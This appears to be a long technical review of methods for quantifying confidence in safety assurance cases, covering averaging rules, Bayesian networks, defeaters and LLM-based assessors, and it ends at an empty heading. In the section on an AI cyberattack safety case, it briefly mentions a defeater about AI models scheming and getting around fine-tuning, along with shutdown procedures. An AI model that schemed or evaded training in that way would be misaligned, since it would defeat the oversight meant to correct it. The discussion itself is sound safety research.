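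Suppose someone entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20. The proof no longer shows what it should, and the scores for that hazard become 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. Overall sufficiency falls only to (19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765.

An assessor might instead score the invalid proof as missing evidence, with 0.05 for insufficiency and 0.9 for uncertainty. Overall sufficiency is still exactly 0.765. Overall insufficiency falls from 0.139 to 0.098 and overall uncertainty rises from 0.096 to 0.137, but neither score looks alarming in either case.

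Field data barely change overall sufficiency either. In another version, operating history shows that hazard 21 occurs far more often than claimed in the case. Sufficiency for that hazard drops from 0.815 to 0.326, but overall sufficiency is still 0.777.

Graydon and Holloway also test whether the figure depends on how engineers divide up the hazards. They keep the invalid proof and relabel the first 19 hazards as one broad hazard, without changing the system, its protections or the evidence. They report that sufficiency falls from 0.765 to 0.079, which changes the argument from acceptable to unacceptable.

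This result contains an arithmetic error. The three remaining sufficiency scores, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.815, add up to 1.665, which was divided by 21 instead of three to give 0.079. The correct averages are 0.555 for sufficiency, 0.370 for insufficiency and 0.075 for uncertainty. Relabelling therefore matters, but much less than reported.

The corrected figure also makes the masking look worse. Ayoub and colleagues give no formal test for accepting an argument, but they reject one argument because its uncertainty is very high relative to its sufficiency. Here the uncertainty of 0.075 is small relative to the sufficiency of 0.555, so the argument would probably pass, even though the proof for one of its three hazards is invalid.

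Under Yamamoto's technique, relabelling nine of the ten hazards as one lowers the result from 1.85 to 1.25, which changes the verdict from "strongly satisfied" to "satisfied".

Both calculations give every hazard equal weight, as the published examples do. If the merged hazard keeps the combined weight of the 19 it replaces, overall sufficiency stays at 0.765. Sensible weights therefore prevent relabelling from changing the figure, but the figure still barely reflects the invalid proof.

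A team can also raise the overall figure by relabelling its subclaims. Suppose the cone detector's field record contradicts the claim, and the team splits the recall subclaim into ten subclaims for different distances and lanes, each with a confidence of 0.95. With equal weights, the average rises from 0.78 to 0.89, although nobody has learned anything new about the detector.

### Almost total distrust of the hazard list

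A Bayesian network by Zhao and colleagues has a different weakness. In their example, an assessor is 90% confident that engineers have eliminated the two known hazards and 85% confident that the hazard list is complete. The network gives 89.5% confidence that the system is safe.

Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence in the hazard list. Raising it to 99.9% gives 90.0% confidence that the system is safe. Lowering it to 0.1% still gives 86.4%, even though the assessor is then almost certain that the list omits significant hazards.

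All three results fit the formula 0.90 × (1 − 0.04 × doubt about the list). However much the assessor distrusts the list, this can reduce the figure by at most 4%. The cause is a small table of probabilities inside the network. It lets an incomplete list count against the system only if the missing information is obtainable, and even then only 20% of the time. Zhao and colleagues themselves call the table "very arbitrary". (The inputs as printed would give about 75% instead of 86.4%, which is still far too high.)

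The network represents doubt about the hazard list, so readers would assume that the figure accounts for it. They can quickly check whether it does by changing an input to an extreme value and recalculating, as Graydon and Holloway did.

### Counter-evidence that never enters the calculation

Sometimes information is lost before any combination rule applies. A technique by Nair and colleagues assesses a hazard log partly through a checklist, which includes whether there is information on the competence of the staff. Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers with a long record of incompetence, one of whom writes the log while the other checks it. There is plenty of information on their competence, they work independently, and they have attended the training, so the answers can all be "absolutely" and the log may earn very high confidence.

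A checklist for the cone detector could easily have the same flaw. The answer to "Has an independent team reviewed the labels?" is yes even if the team found that 5% of them were wrong.

Summarising two related quantities separately can also hide how their values are paired. The SERENE project's method includes a pattern that judges safety from how often failures occur and how severe they are. Graydon and Holloway describe two systems with the same four failure rates and the same four severities, paired in nearly opposite ways. The most frequent failure is the mildest in one system and the most severe in the other, where the expected harm is about a million times as great. The pattern gives both systems the same result because it doesn't record which rate belongs to which severity.

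A report on the cone detector would have this problem if it gave separate distributions for miss rates and distances to the cones. The reader couldn't tell whether the detector misses distant cones, which it will have another chance to detect a second later, or the nearest ones.

### Checking soundness before calculating

Bloomfield and Rushby answer the critique in their December 2025 report. They concede that most methods, including their own, are "not particularly sensitive" to low confidence in one subclaim among many. Their defence is that such a subclaim should never reach the calculation. Assessors first have to do two other things:

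1. They look for defeaters and must resolve each one or knowingly accept it as a residual doubt that poses negligible risk. Counter-evidence is a reason for doubt, so the finished case contains only favourable evidence.
2. They check that the argument is logically sound. Each claim has to follow from its subclaims, and the assessors have to judge every subclaim true.

Assessors calculate confidence only after they have judged the subclaims true. A subclaim with very low confidence "would surely not have been adjudged true", so the assessment stops until someone repairs the case.

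For the contradicted field record, this means that the team investigates the misses instead of reporting 0.78. It likewise investigates the invalid proof among 21 hazards, which an overall sufficiency of 0.765 would have hidden.

The distrusted hazard list would also stop the assessment. In this case the overall figure would reveal the problem too, because Bloomfield and Rushby multiply confidence in the subclaims by confidence in the sideclaim that the list is complete. With 90% confidence in the subclaims and 0.1% in the sideclaim, the result is 0.09%, which is too low for anyone to think the system is safe.

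They also see a use for the calculation after the logical check. The check treats each subclaim as true or not true, so it can't single out one that the assessors accepted with less certainty than the others. Assessors can use the numbers to find such a subclaim and re-examine it.

Their answer on relabelling is less convincing. They take two subclaims with confidences of 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. Replacing the first with ten smaller subclaims, all at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call this example "contrived" because an argument usually divides naturally into parts, and splitting it into smaller parts would change the confidence in each. For example, if engineers split a test campaign into ten, each small campaign justifies less confidence than the whole.

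That is true when engineers divide the evidence, but in the relabelling examples they divide the claim and keep the evidence. An assessor who is 95% confident that the system controls every state covered by a broad hazard must be at least 95% confident about each state separately, so the average does rise to 90.9% or more. Bloomfield and Rushby's weighted average is a better answer, because the result stays at 72.5% if the ten new subclaims share the weight of the one they replace. Someone still has to justify the weights, which may be hard when a hazard is rare and poorly understood.

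### Who decides that a subclaim is true?

When confidence in a subclaim is 0.10, it is easy to decide whether to judge it true. But Bloomfield and Rushby don't say how much confidence an assessor needs to judge a subclaim true, and most real disagreements will be about subclaims with intermediate confidence.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* uses Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, partly because it was meant to address concerns about quantitative methods. In one example, the claim that the developer will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week rests on three subclaims with confidences of 48%, 81% and 56%. The first subclaim is more likely to be false than true, yet the study still calculates an overall figure. When Bloomfield and Rushby revisit the example, they confirm that multiplying the confidences is the right rule and report 21.772%, but they don't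 remark that the assessment should have stopped at the first subclaim. The low result doesn't hide the weak subclaim here, but averaging the three confidences would have given 62% and hidden it.

An explicit gate would remove some of this discretion. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) uses gates to evaluate the actions that language models recommend to operators of industrial plants. A recommended action must pass five levels of checks on matters such as evidence, authority and physical consequences. If it fails any of them, it gets no aggregate score, so a strong result elsewhere can't compensate. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the checks rely on engineering judgements that people write and others need to review.

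Suppose the cone detector's assessors adopt a similar rule and report no overall figure if any subclaim is below 0.5. The contradicted field record, at 0.10, correctly fails. A missing record that counts as exactly 0.5 passes, and the average is 0.86. If the team leaves the subclaim out, the case still passes, and the average is 0.95. The rule checks only the listed subclaims, so the assessors need a separate sideclaim that those subclaims are enough, and they must assess it just as strictly.

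The overall figure can also hide defeaters that fall short of refuting a claim. Herd and Heinemann note that a qualitative defeater either refutes its target or leaves it unchanged. If a critic points out that the night tests used only two roads, the assessors may decide that this isn't serious enough to refute the claim about night and rain. That claim then stays at 0.95, and the objection doesn't affect the overall figure.

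An overall confidence figure can leave out residual doubts completely. Bloomfield and Rushby sort these doubts by the risk they pose and limit how many minor ones a case may contain. For example, ten warnings that an automated analysis could not settle might be acceptable, but not 100. When assessors calculate the overall figure, they may ignore the accepted doubts because they have already judged them negligible, or they may assign a confidence to each doubt and include it.

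If the cone detector's assessors accept the missing field record as a minor doubt and choose to ignore it, the average is again 0.95, just as it is when a team leaves the subclaim out without saying so. The difference is that the assessors give a written reason, which someone else can challenge.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for such reasons. Each card states why a defeater was raised or dismissed, the assumptions behind that judgement, and how badly the defeater could damage the argument. The proposal treats dismissals as especially important to document. *Defeater Cards* also warns that people can manipulate confidence measures to create an illusion of rigour. A card for the missing field record might say that the function will run in only 200 cars for the first six months. If the company expands to 20,000 cars after a month, a reviewer can see that the reason for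 accepting the doubt no longer applies.

### Can an argument about a learned component be deductive?

Bloomfield and Rushby say that logical soundness requires each claim to follow deductively from its subclaims, so that it can't be false if they are all true. Elsewhere in the same report, they call deductive steps preferable but "not always feasible" and allow assessors to reduce confidence when an inference is uncertain. Checking the soundness of an uncertain step then means judging whether the inference is strong enough.

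*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) gives a reason to expect many such steps. Without a complete specification, engineers have to infer inductively, from evidence about a component's design and performance, that it meets its safety requirements. Finding 2,334 of 2,440 cones, for example, doesn't entail anything about cones on other roads.

Parts of an argument can still be deductive. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, worked on a pedestrian detector that draws boxes around people in images. A slightly misplaced box can leave out part of a person. They added a conventional processing step after the detector to handle its boxes more conservatively, wrote an argument that this step is effective, and translated the argument into statements for a theorem prover. In doing so, they found that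 the original argument lacked some necessary claims and that the Dempster-Shafer rules used for semi-formal arguments have a limitation.

The discovery of missing claims supports the soundness-first approach, since averaging the existing claims would not have revealed them. But a proof about the conventional code that runs after the detector needs premises about the detector's output. If one premise limits how far a bounding box can be from the person, engineers have to support it with tests on a sample of images.

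An author can make almost any step deductive by adding a sideclaim. For the cone detector, the sideclaim could be "if recall on the test images is at least 95%, then recall on the road is too". Together with the test result, this entails the claim about the road. All the uncertainty about whether the images represent the road is now in the sideclaim, and checking the logic can't resolve it. Writing the sideclaim down still helps, because a reviewer can question a stated condition more easily than an unstated one.

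Bloomfield and Rushby set a stronger standard, that no credible new information would change the assessment. Their method may meet it for a short program with a complete specification. But the cone detector's makers should expect new styles of cone and wet autumns, and either would be credible new information.

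## Have these figures been shown to be trustworthy?

A rule that rejects any case with a subclaim below 0.5 is useful only if an assessor's 0.4 reliably means something different from an assessor's 0.6. The combination rules also depend on the reliability of assessors' judgments, because they start from numbers that people supply.

Graydon and Holloway suggest three tests for a method that turns such judgements into a confidence figure:

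- Different assessors who apply it to the same argument should get similar results.
- Different but acceptable arguments for the same system should also get similar results, since no two teams will write the same argument.
- Systems with higher figures should have fewer accidents and incidents.

The first two tests are necessary but easy to pass, since a method that always reports "medium confidence" would pass both. Only the third test compares the reported figure with what actually happens.

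Only two of the twelve techniques that Graydon and Holloway reviewed in 2016 had direct evidence to support them, one from an experiment and one from a survey. Several of the other papers relied on the good reputation of the underlying mathematics. Nair and colleagues, who ran the survey, also pointed out that their theory obeys sensible axioms, such as that a conclusion whose premises all have the same grade gets that grade too. But taking the weaker of two grades satisfies the same axioms and gives different figures, so the axioms can't show that any particular figure is right.

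### Do assessors agree?

Cyra and Górski ran the experiment both to set the parameters of their Dempster-Shafer method and to test it. They divided 31 master's students into three groups, each working on a different kind of argument step. The students saw how well supported the premises were and judged the conclusion on a five-point verbal scale. They then judged some of the conclusions again.

A student's second judgement typically differed from the first by 0.62 to 1.03 scale steps, depending on the kind of argument. The method's result typically differed from the student's judgement by 0.66 to 1.10 steps. The two ranges are similar, which Graydon and Holloway call encouraging.

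This comparison slightly favours the method, because both of a student's judgements contain random error, while a calculated result doesn't vary. If the two errors are independent and equally large, a method that matched the student's settled opinion exactly would differ from a single judgement by only 0.44 to 0.73 of a step. The students' inconsistency therefore probably explains only part of the method's error.

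Graydon and Holloway have larger concerns. Cyra and Górski apparently used the same data to set the parameters and to test the method, so the method may fit these examples better than new ones. Each group had only about ten students and five example arguments, and experienced assessors might judge differently. The students may also have been wrong. If people generally overrate a certain kind of argument, a method that reproduces their judgements will overrate it too. The repeat judgements measure only how consistent each person is, so they don't show whether different people agree.

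In a neighbouring field, *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports how closely two assessors agreed when they used a written rubric to score the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases and were within one level in 29. Weighted kappa, on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily it penalised large differences. The assessors disagreed most when a document described a control but nothing they could inspect showed that it was in force. The cone detector's assessors would face the same problem if a plan said that a second team checks the labels but there was no record of any check.

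Scoring a control against a rubric is probably easier than judging confidence in a safety claim, and two assessors is a very small sample. Even so, one-level disagreements can matter a great deal once a formula combines the scores. If one assessor gives each of the cone detector's five subclaims 0.95 and another gives each 0.90, the products are 0.77 and 0.59. With 34 pieces of evidence, scoring each item 0.98 instead of 0.99 lowers the overall figure from 71% to 50%. Averaging the scores would keep the disagreement small, but it would also hide a failed subclaim.

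### Does the figure survive a harmless change?

The main evidence on the second test is Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. In three of the twelve techniques, the figure changed when they merely relabelled the hazards. They made these changes themselves. In a fuller test, several teams would each write an argument for the same system and then compare their figures. No published study seems to have done this.

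In *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Diemert (2026) tests a newer method called Certus more systematically. Users of Certus describe their belief in words, from "reject" to "certain", and write rules for how belief in lower claims affects the claim above. Diemert examines how belief changes as it passes through deep and broad arguments, how sensitive the results are to the inputs, and whether the rules can express the reasoning in real arguments, and also presents a case study of a medical ventilator. These are useful checks on the calculation, but the calculation can be stable even when the judgements entered into it are poor.

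### Do higher figures go with fewer incidents?

No published study seems to have compared confidence figures with later incidents. Accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety cases confidential, so Graydon and Holloway suggest that researchers would first have to compile a substantial historical record. Eight years later, Diemert and colleagues were still asking for controlled experiments and large case studies.

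The record would have to be large because the figures are meant to be high. Suppose assessors report 99% confidence in the top claims for 100 systems, but the right figure is 95%. About five of the claims would then be false, when the assessors expect one. Four or more false claims would be strong evidence against the 99% figure, because there would be only a 2% chance of seeing that many if it were correct. If the right figure were 95%, the chance would be 74%. So even with 100 systems, the error would go undetected about a quarter of the time, assuming every false claim came to light. Some might stay hidden, since a cone detector that is worse than its makers believe might run for years without causing an accident.

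Confidence in subclaims is easier to check than confidence in the top-level claim. If assessors give 93% confidence to many subclaims like "recall is at least 95%", larger tests can later show how many were true. Asaadi and colleagues did something similar by counting how often their taxiing aircraft's errors fell within the predicted margins. A close match between confidence and results would support the figures for those subclaims, but it wouldn't validate the step from the subclaims to "the function is acceptably safe".

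### What practitioners think

In the survey by Nair and colleagues, 21 safety experts watched a presentation about the method and then answered questions. Four strongly agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence, nine agreed and eight were neutral. Graydon and Holloway note that people in surveys sometimes give the answers they think the researchers want. The experts also had no data on how accurate the method was, so their answers show little more than that it looked plausible to them.

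The 19 practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed were much less favourable to quantitative methods. All had used some form of review, twelve had used defeaters, and nine had used checklists, often based on standards. Only two had applied a quantitative method to a real system. Thirteen viewed such methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

Their main reasons were:

- They didn't know whether the methods gave trustworthy results. Some thought that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because managers and regulators might trust it.
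- A few numbers can't hold all the detail in an assurance case.
- A number is hard to defend. One interviewee imagined telling a regulator that the company was 86% confident the system wouldn't harm anyone, and then having to prove the 86%.
- Engineers may understand their evidence well and still be unable to turn it into a reliable number.

Ten interviewees also said the results were difficult to interpret. If a calculation gives 0.82, for example, it may be unclear whether that is enough to deploy the system, or whether 0.87 would be enough after more work. Graydon and Holloway had noticed the same gap in the research papers, few of which explain how to make a decision from the figure.

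These interviews are better evidence of the methods' reputation than of their accuracy. Eleven of the thirteen critics knew of quantitative methods but had never used one on a real system, and another had not heard of them before the interview. Of the two people with real experience, one's opinion was unclear and the other was positive, having found it useful to give experts a starting figure, even an arbitrary one, and let them react to it.

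The interviewees had doubts about their preferred methods too. One thought the industry relies too heavily on peer review, and several pointed out it is hard to know when to stop looking for defeaters. Their preference for review doesn't show that two reviewers would reach the same verdict.

### How much work do the numbers take?

Thirteen of the 19 interviewees named extra work as a barrier to assessing confidence. Some techniques do require a lot of work. One in Graydon and Holloway's review requires twelve network nodes, nine probabilities and a probability table for every step of the argument. Another requires at least 51 diagram elements for every piece of evidence, or more than 5,600 for a case with 110 pieces.

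Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate the effort for three methods. They model an argument as a regular tree, with a size based on six published arguments that have 370 elements on average. They assume that each judgement about evidence takes five minutes and each decision about how claims combine takes 30 seconds. In the typical case, software supplies default settings for four argument steps in five. These are the results for about 350 elements:

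| Method | Decisions, typical case | Hours, typical case | Decisions without defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 13 | 10,141 |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 14 | 971 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 735 | 26 | 1,716 |

(Without defaults, Diemert and Weber give 270 hours for Certus, but their own timings imply about 94.)

Diemert and Weber based the estimate of two or three working days on timings they chose by intuition, and they describe the results as rough illustrations. Certus is also their own method, and Diemert works for a company that sells assurance case software. If the estimate is right, the work would be a small addition to a safety case that takes months to write.

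Most of the Dempster-Shafer method's extra time comes from the assumption that each of the two judgements it needs per piece of evidence takes five minutes. An assessor who has already read the evidence might need only 30 seconds for the second judgement, which would reduce the total from 26 hours to about 16.

Judging evidence takes most of the time in all three methods, and five minutes seems short for deciding whether a set of test images represents the roads. If each of the model's 132 pieces of evidence took an hour, Certus and the Bayesian network would each need around 135 hours. A careful reviewer would have to do most of that reading anyway, so producing the numbers may add fairly little time.

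### An attempt on a safety case for AI

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies these methods to an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of helping people carry out cyberattacks. The researchers expanded a published template and calculated confidence for one fragment, the claim that the developer will detect any new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days.

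Three subclaims support it. Each depends on some evidence and on a sideclaim, such as "the shutdown test was realistic".

| Subclaim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the sideclaim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| The developer updates the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The developer takes the system offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

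Multiplying the values in the last column gives 0.22, the figure that Bloomfield and Rushby later quoted. The researchers also include a sideclaim that the three activities follow each other without delay, and 80% confidence in it lowers the result to 0.17. The sum of doubts gives a negative number, which the researchers round up to zero.

All seven inputs are hypothetical, so 0.17 isn't an estimate of how safe any AI system is. Working backwards gives a more general result. To reach 95% confidence in this small fragment, an assessor would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven inputs under either rule. With 34 inputs, the product rule would require about 99.85% for each. The researchers doubt that anyone could justify that much confidence in predictions such as whether executives would shut down a profitable system.

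They accept that the formulas are partly responsible. The same team and budget might serve all three activities, so the subclaims are probably not independent, and a conditional chain would suit this sequence better. An argument with several diverse lines of support might also do better. But they expect confidence in the complete case could easily fall to zero under the two rules they used. They conclude that the numbers are most useful for comparisons and "what if" questions, and that a detailed shared understanding between developers and regulators may be a more realistic goal than a trusted overall figure.

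### Language models as assessors

The same researchers tried using language models to supply probabilities, partly because they had no access to human experts. They gave 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini roles such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy estimated a probability, received a summary of the others' answers and could revise its estimate, for up to five rounds.

They first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, about events after the model's training data ended. They found the panel better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often events happened. Its answers were also less extreme. A forecaster can be well calibrated by giving probabilities close to the average frequency, so calibration alone doesn't show that the panel could tell likely events from unlikely ones.

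The panel then estimated the chance that each of eight defeaters in the cyberattack case was justified. Seven estimates fell between 62% and 73%. The eighth, for the possibility that models scheme and get around fine-tuning, was 19%. Over ten runs, the standard deviation for each defeater was between four and seven percentage points. The estimates were therefore fairly repeatable, but a single run could easily rank several of the seven differently. All 50 "experts" were the same model, so they probably shared many of its mistakes. The researchers also had no correct answers to compare the estimates with.

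In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review the safety arguments in the same four published assurance cases. Each model reviewed each case against four criteria, with three kinds of prompt and five repetitions, which gave 960 reviews in total. The models rated each case from 1 (entirely correct) to 5 (entirely incorrect).

The models' average ratings were similar, mostly around 3, which hid how little the models agreed on individual cases. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, close to what chance would produce, and was negative in nine of twelve comparisons. The measure is strict here because it normally counts a disagreement between 2 and 3 as heavily as one between 1 and 5. The results also come from only four cases.

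The written reviews were more useful than the ratings. In the safety case for an infusion pump, DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified that the claim "overinfusion is mitigated" had no evidence and suggested what to add. Two different claims in the same case had the same label, and Gemini described both as unsupported, although one had support. All four models sometimes missed claims that the diagrams marked as unfinished. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still need to check and complete the reviews.

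These models date from mid-2025 or earlier and are far behind the current ones, so their error rates are probably out of date. Better models might also agree more often. That agreement would be evidence of accuracy only if the models weren't making the same mistakes, and checking this would require testing them on assurance cases with known flaws.

### Is estimating useful even if the number isn't?

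Supporters of quantitative methods can accept much of this criticism and still recommend making the estimates. The researchers who studied the cyberattack case didn't trust the final number but found that the process of estimating it could improve a safety case. Assessors have to say what each claim depends on before they can give it a probability, and the calculation then helps them decide which doubt to investigate first.

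In the example, one defeater concerns attacks that go unnoticed for weeks, and another concerns managers who ignore the shutdown procedure. Refuting the first would raise confidence in the fragment from 0.17 to 0.25, and refuting the second would raise it only to 0.20. This ranking is more robust than the figures themselves. Under the product rule, refuting the first defeater multiplies confidence by 0.85/0.6, or about 1.4, and refuting the second multiplies it by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. The other inputs don't affect these ratios, so an assessor could be badly wrong about them and still get the order right, as long as these four numbers are roughly correct.

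One defence of calculating confidence is that assessors need some way to judge it, and an imperfect calculation is better than nothing. Graydon and Holloway reply that an unproven number can be riskier than an equally unproven verbal judgement, because people trust it more when it looks precise. Another defence is that calculation is more systematic than unaided judgement. They reply that a systematic method can still be wrong, and that qualitative reviews can be systematic too.

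It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the numbers. One of Diemert and colleagues' interviewees described a company that had produced safety cases for several releases of its product. When its engineers first searched systematically for reasons to doubt the argument, they found about 25 problems they had missed, about a dozen of them hard to fix. The search didn't require them to estimate any probabilities. A fair test would give two groups the same case with known flaws, ask both to look for reasons to doubt it, and ask only one to estimate confidence as well.

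## Can confidence be reported without a number?

The engineers found about 25 overlooked problems in their company's safety case by looking for reasons to doubt the argument, and they didn't need a probability to describe them. Several groups of researchers have developed similar ways to report confidence, in words or as a list of doubts. These methods are also closer than numerical ones to the reviews and checklists that most of Diemert and colleagues' interviewees preferred.

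The cone detector's subclaim about night and rain is a good test case because there is little evidence for it. Suppose engineers have driven two roads on dry nights, where the detector found 288 of 300 cones, and have tested rain only in simulation. An assessor might call this "confidence 0.7", but nobody could work out from that number what to test next.

### A second argument about confidence

Many safety cases mix statements about the system with statements about the evidence. "The detector finds cones at night" describes how the car behaves, while "a second team checked the labels" is a reason to trust a test. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues propose writing two linked arguments instead. The safety argument covers only the hazards and how the system controls them. The confidence argument explains why a sceptical reader should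 believe each step of the safety argument, including each use of evidence and each piece of context, such as a hazard list. At every step, its authors have to show that:

- there are grounds for believing the step;
- they have identified the gaps in their knowledge, which Hawkins and colleagues call assurance deficits;
- the remaining deficits are too small to cause concern.

A deficit may be tolerable if counter-evidence is unlikely to exist, or if the rest of the argument barely depends on the point. In one example, the safety argument for an insulin pump relies on the design document, which would be misleading if a patient had altered the pump. Hawkins and colleagues accept this deficit because there are no reports of tampering and the pump's own checks would probably reveal it. If a deficit is not tolerable, engineers can change the design, restrict how people use the system, add an independent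 line of evidence or strengthen the existing evidence.

For the cone detector's night test, the grounds are the 288 cones found and records showing that the testers used the current software and that a second team checked the labels. The deficits are that the engineers drove only two roads and never tested in real rain. The lack of rain tests is hard to tolerate, because nobody knows whether the detector responds to simulated spray as it does to real spray, and no other test would reveal a difference. The team could restrict the function by switching it off whenever the wipers are running, but would still have to drive more roads at night.

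Each deficit also gives reviewers a place to start looking for counter-evidence. But the people who want the system approved usually write the confidence argument, and they can make a weak excuse sound reasonable. A lack of tampering reports, for example, is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed and reported tampering. The published template also lets authors justify a deficit in just one of the two ways, so they could accept a disastrous possibility because they think it unlikely. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, puts more weight on the process and wants developers to look for ways the system may be unsafe, partly to counter confirmation bias.

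### Counting the doubts

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, build the whole assessment around doubts. In their method, eliminative argumentation, a successful test counts for nothing until somebody says which doubt it removes. They look for three kinds of defeater, which for the night and rain subclaim might be:

- *Rebutting*, a reason the claim would be false: the detector misses cones in the glare of oncoming headlights.
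- *Undermining*, a reason the evidence would be wrong: the night test used an old version of the software.
- *Undercutting*, a reason the evidence might be correct and the claim still false: the two roads are unusually well lit.

The engineers then try to eliminate each defeater and report how many they have eliminated. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), apply this to the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. They identify six defeaters and treat four as eliminated, including the possibility that experts reviewed an outdated design. The remaining two are that the people in the user trials were not typical and that the conditions of use were not typical. They write the result as "4|6", read as "four out of six".

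They call this a Baconian probability, after Francis Bacon, but insist that it is not a fraction. In an example from their 2012 report, a program has four blocks of code, and the claim is that no block contains an error that would make every run through it fail. One successful test passes through three blocks, eliminating three of four defeaters. If the engineers had instead listed the program's two possible paths, the same test would have eliminated one of two. One doubt remains either way, so it makes no sense to say that confidence is 75% in one case and 50% in the other.

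Ordinary probability gives a very different result for the same test. If each block has a one in 1,000 chance of containing such an error, the program is 99.6% likely to be free of them before any testing and 99.9% likely afterwards. A claim can therefore be almost certainly true even when none of its four defeaters has been eliminated. Conversely, a team might eliminate 28 of 29 defeaters and be left with one that is probably correct. Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge that some defeaters are more likely than others but leave weighting them for later work.

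The count also depends on who writes the list. In *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases*, the research institute fortiss describes a feature of its modelling tool and shows an argument with 15 of 29 defeaters eliminated. Suppose the cone detector's team starts from the same count.

| What the team does | Count | If misread as a percentage | Doubts left on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the original list | 15 of 29 | 52% | 14 |
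| Adds 20 trivial doubts and eliminates them all | 35 of 49 | 71% | 14 |
| Leaves ten of the difficult doubts off the list | 15 of 19 | 79% | 4 |
| Merges the 14 remaining doubts into two broad ones | 15 of 17 | 88% | 2 |
| Searches harder and finds ten more doubts | 15 of 39 | 38% | 24 |

The last team has the worst count, although it is the only one that has learned anything. Goodenough and colleagues recommend paying attention to the doubts that remain instead of the total. Padding the total then gains a team nothing, but a team can still shorten the list of remaining doubts by omitting or merging some. A reader therefore has to see the doubts themselves and know enough about cone detectors to notice if any are missing.

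AI has also made it easy to pad a list of defeaters. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) works with 171 AI-generated defeaters for two industrial cases, one for adaptive cruise control. A sample defeater is that nobody has analysed the internal workings of the machine learning system, so its failures may be unpredictable. This concern is fair but would apply to almost any learned component. *Defeater Cards* reports that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work", and uses the term "defeater hacking" for omitting, misclassifying or selecting defeaters to make an argument look strong. The proposed cards record who raised each doubt, how they discovered it and what risk remains, but *Defeater Cards* acknowledges that teams could still manipulate the list.

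The fortiss tool turns the counts back into a score by combining them up through the argument as a weighted sum and converting the result to belief, disbelief and uncertainty. A larger total number of defeaters lowers the uncertainty, so a team that added ten defeaters and investigated none of them would appear to know more. Defeaters that nobody has eliminated also raise disbelief, even without evidence that they are true.

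Eliminative argumentation has been used commercially. BlackBerry QNX, an operating system supplier, used Bayesian networks in the safety cases for its certifications between 2010 and 2016, then used the eliminative method in 2018. It says the new method appears to make the case more honest, though this is the company's own impression.

### Support, challenges and residual doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) reports three things separately: the support for a claim, the challenges to it and the doubts that remain. A probability is an optional addition once the argument is sound.

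To judge the positive support, assessors distinguish what engineers measured from what they want to conclude. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with American warplanes in the Second World War. Returning aircraft had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engines. The count included only planes that had survived, and planes hit badly in the engines had not come back. The engines were therefore the better place for armour, although the count seemed to favour the fuselage. The cone detector's night images could have a similar gap if test drivers stayed at home on the worst nights.

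When somebody challenges a claim by attaching a defeater to it, that claim and every claim that depends on it become "unsupported" until the team refutes the defeater, changes the system or the argument, or accepts the defeater as a residual doubt. Refuted defeaters stay on file so that a later reviewer with the same worry can read the answer. If a defeater turns out to be correct, the claim normally stays unsupported instead of becoming false. For example, learning that the two test roads were unusually well lit doesn't show that the detector fails on dark ones.

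Assessors then classify the residual doubts by risk:

- *Significant*: a single doubt poses a risk above the threshold for concern. The team must eliminate or mitigate it.
- *Minor*: a single doubt is below the threshold, but many like it could exceed the threshold together.
- *Manageable*: a group of minor doubts is below the threshold in both number and combined severity.
- *Negligible*: many doubts of a similar, trivial kind are below the threshold even when taken together.

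"Significant" and "minor" describe individual doubts and the other two terms describe groups, so the four don't form a single scale. A finished case may contain only negligible doubts and minor ones that are manageable as a group.

For the cone detector, the lack of tests in real rain matters if the function runs in rain. Suppose the team makes the function switch off when the wipers start and drives ten more roads at night. It might then report that tests on 12 roads support detection on dry nights, that reviewers challenged the original choice of roads and the team added more, and that two minor doubts remain, about dirty cones and about drizzle too light to start the wipers. A reader can disagree with any part of that statement, which is much harder to do with a bare 0.9.

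The classification still involves hidden quantities. To decide whether a doubt is minor, assessors have to combine the likelihood that they are wrong about it with the worst possible consequences, then compare the result with a set threshold. To judge a group of doubts, they also have to add up risks that may share a cause. For example, dirty cones and drizzle both reduce contrast, so they could cause misses on the same night.

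Bloomfield and Rushby, who write mainly about conventional systems, regard a "near-complete understanding" of how a system works as essential to justified confidence, but nobody understands the inside of a neural network that well.

### True, false or uncertain

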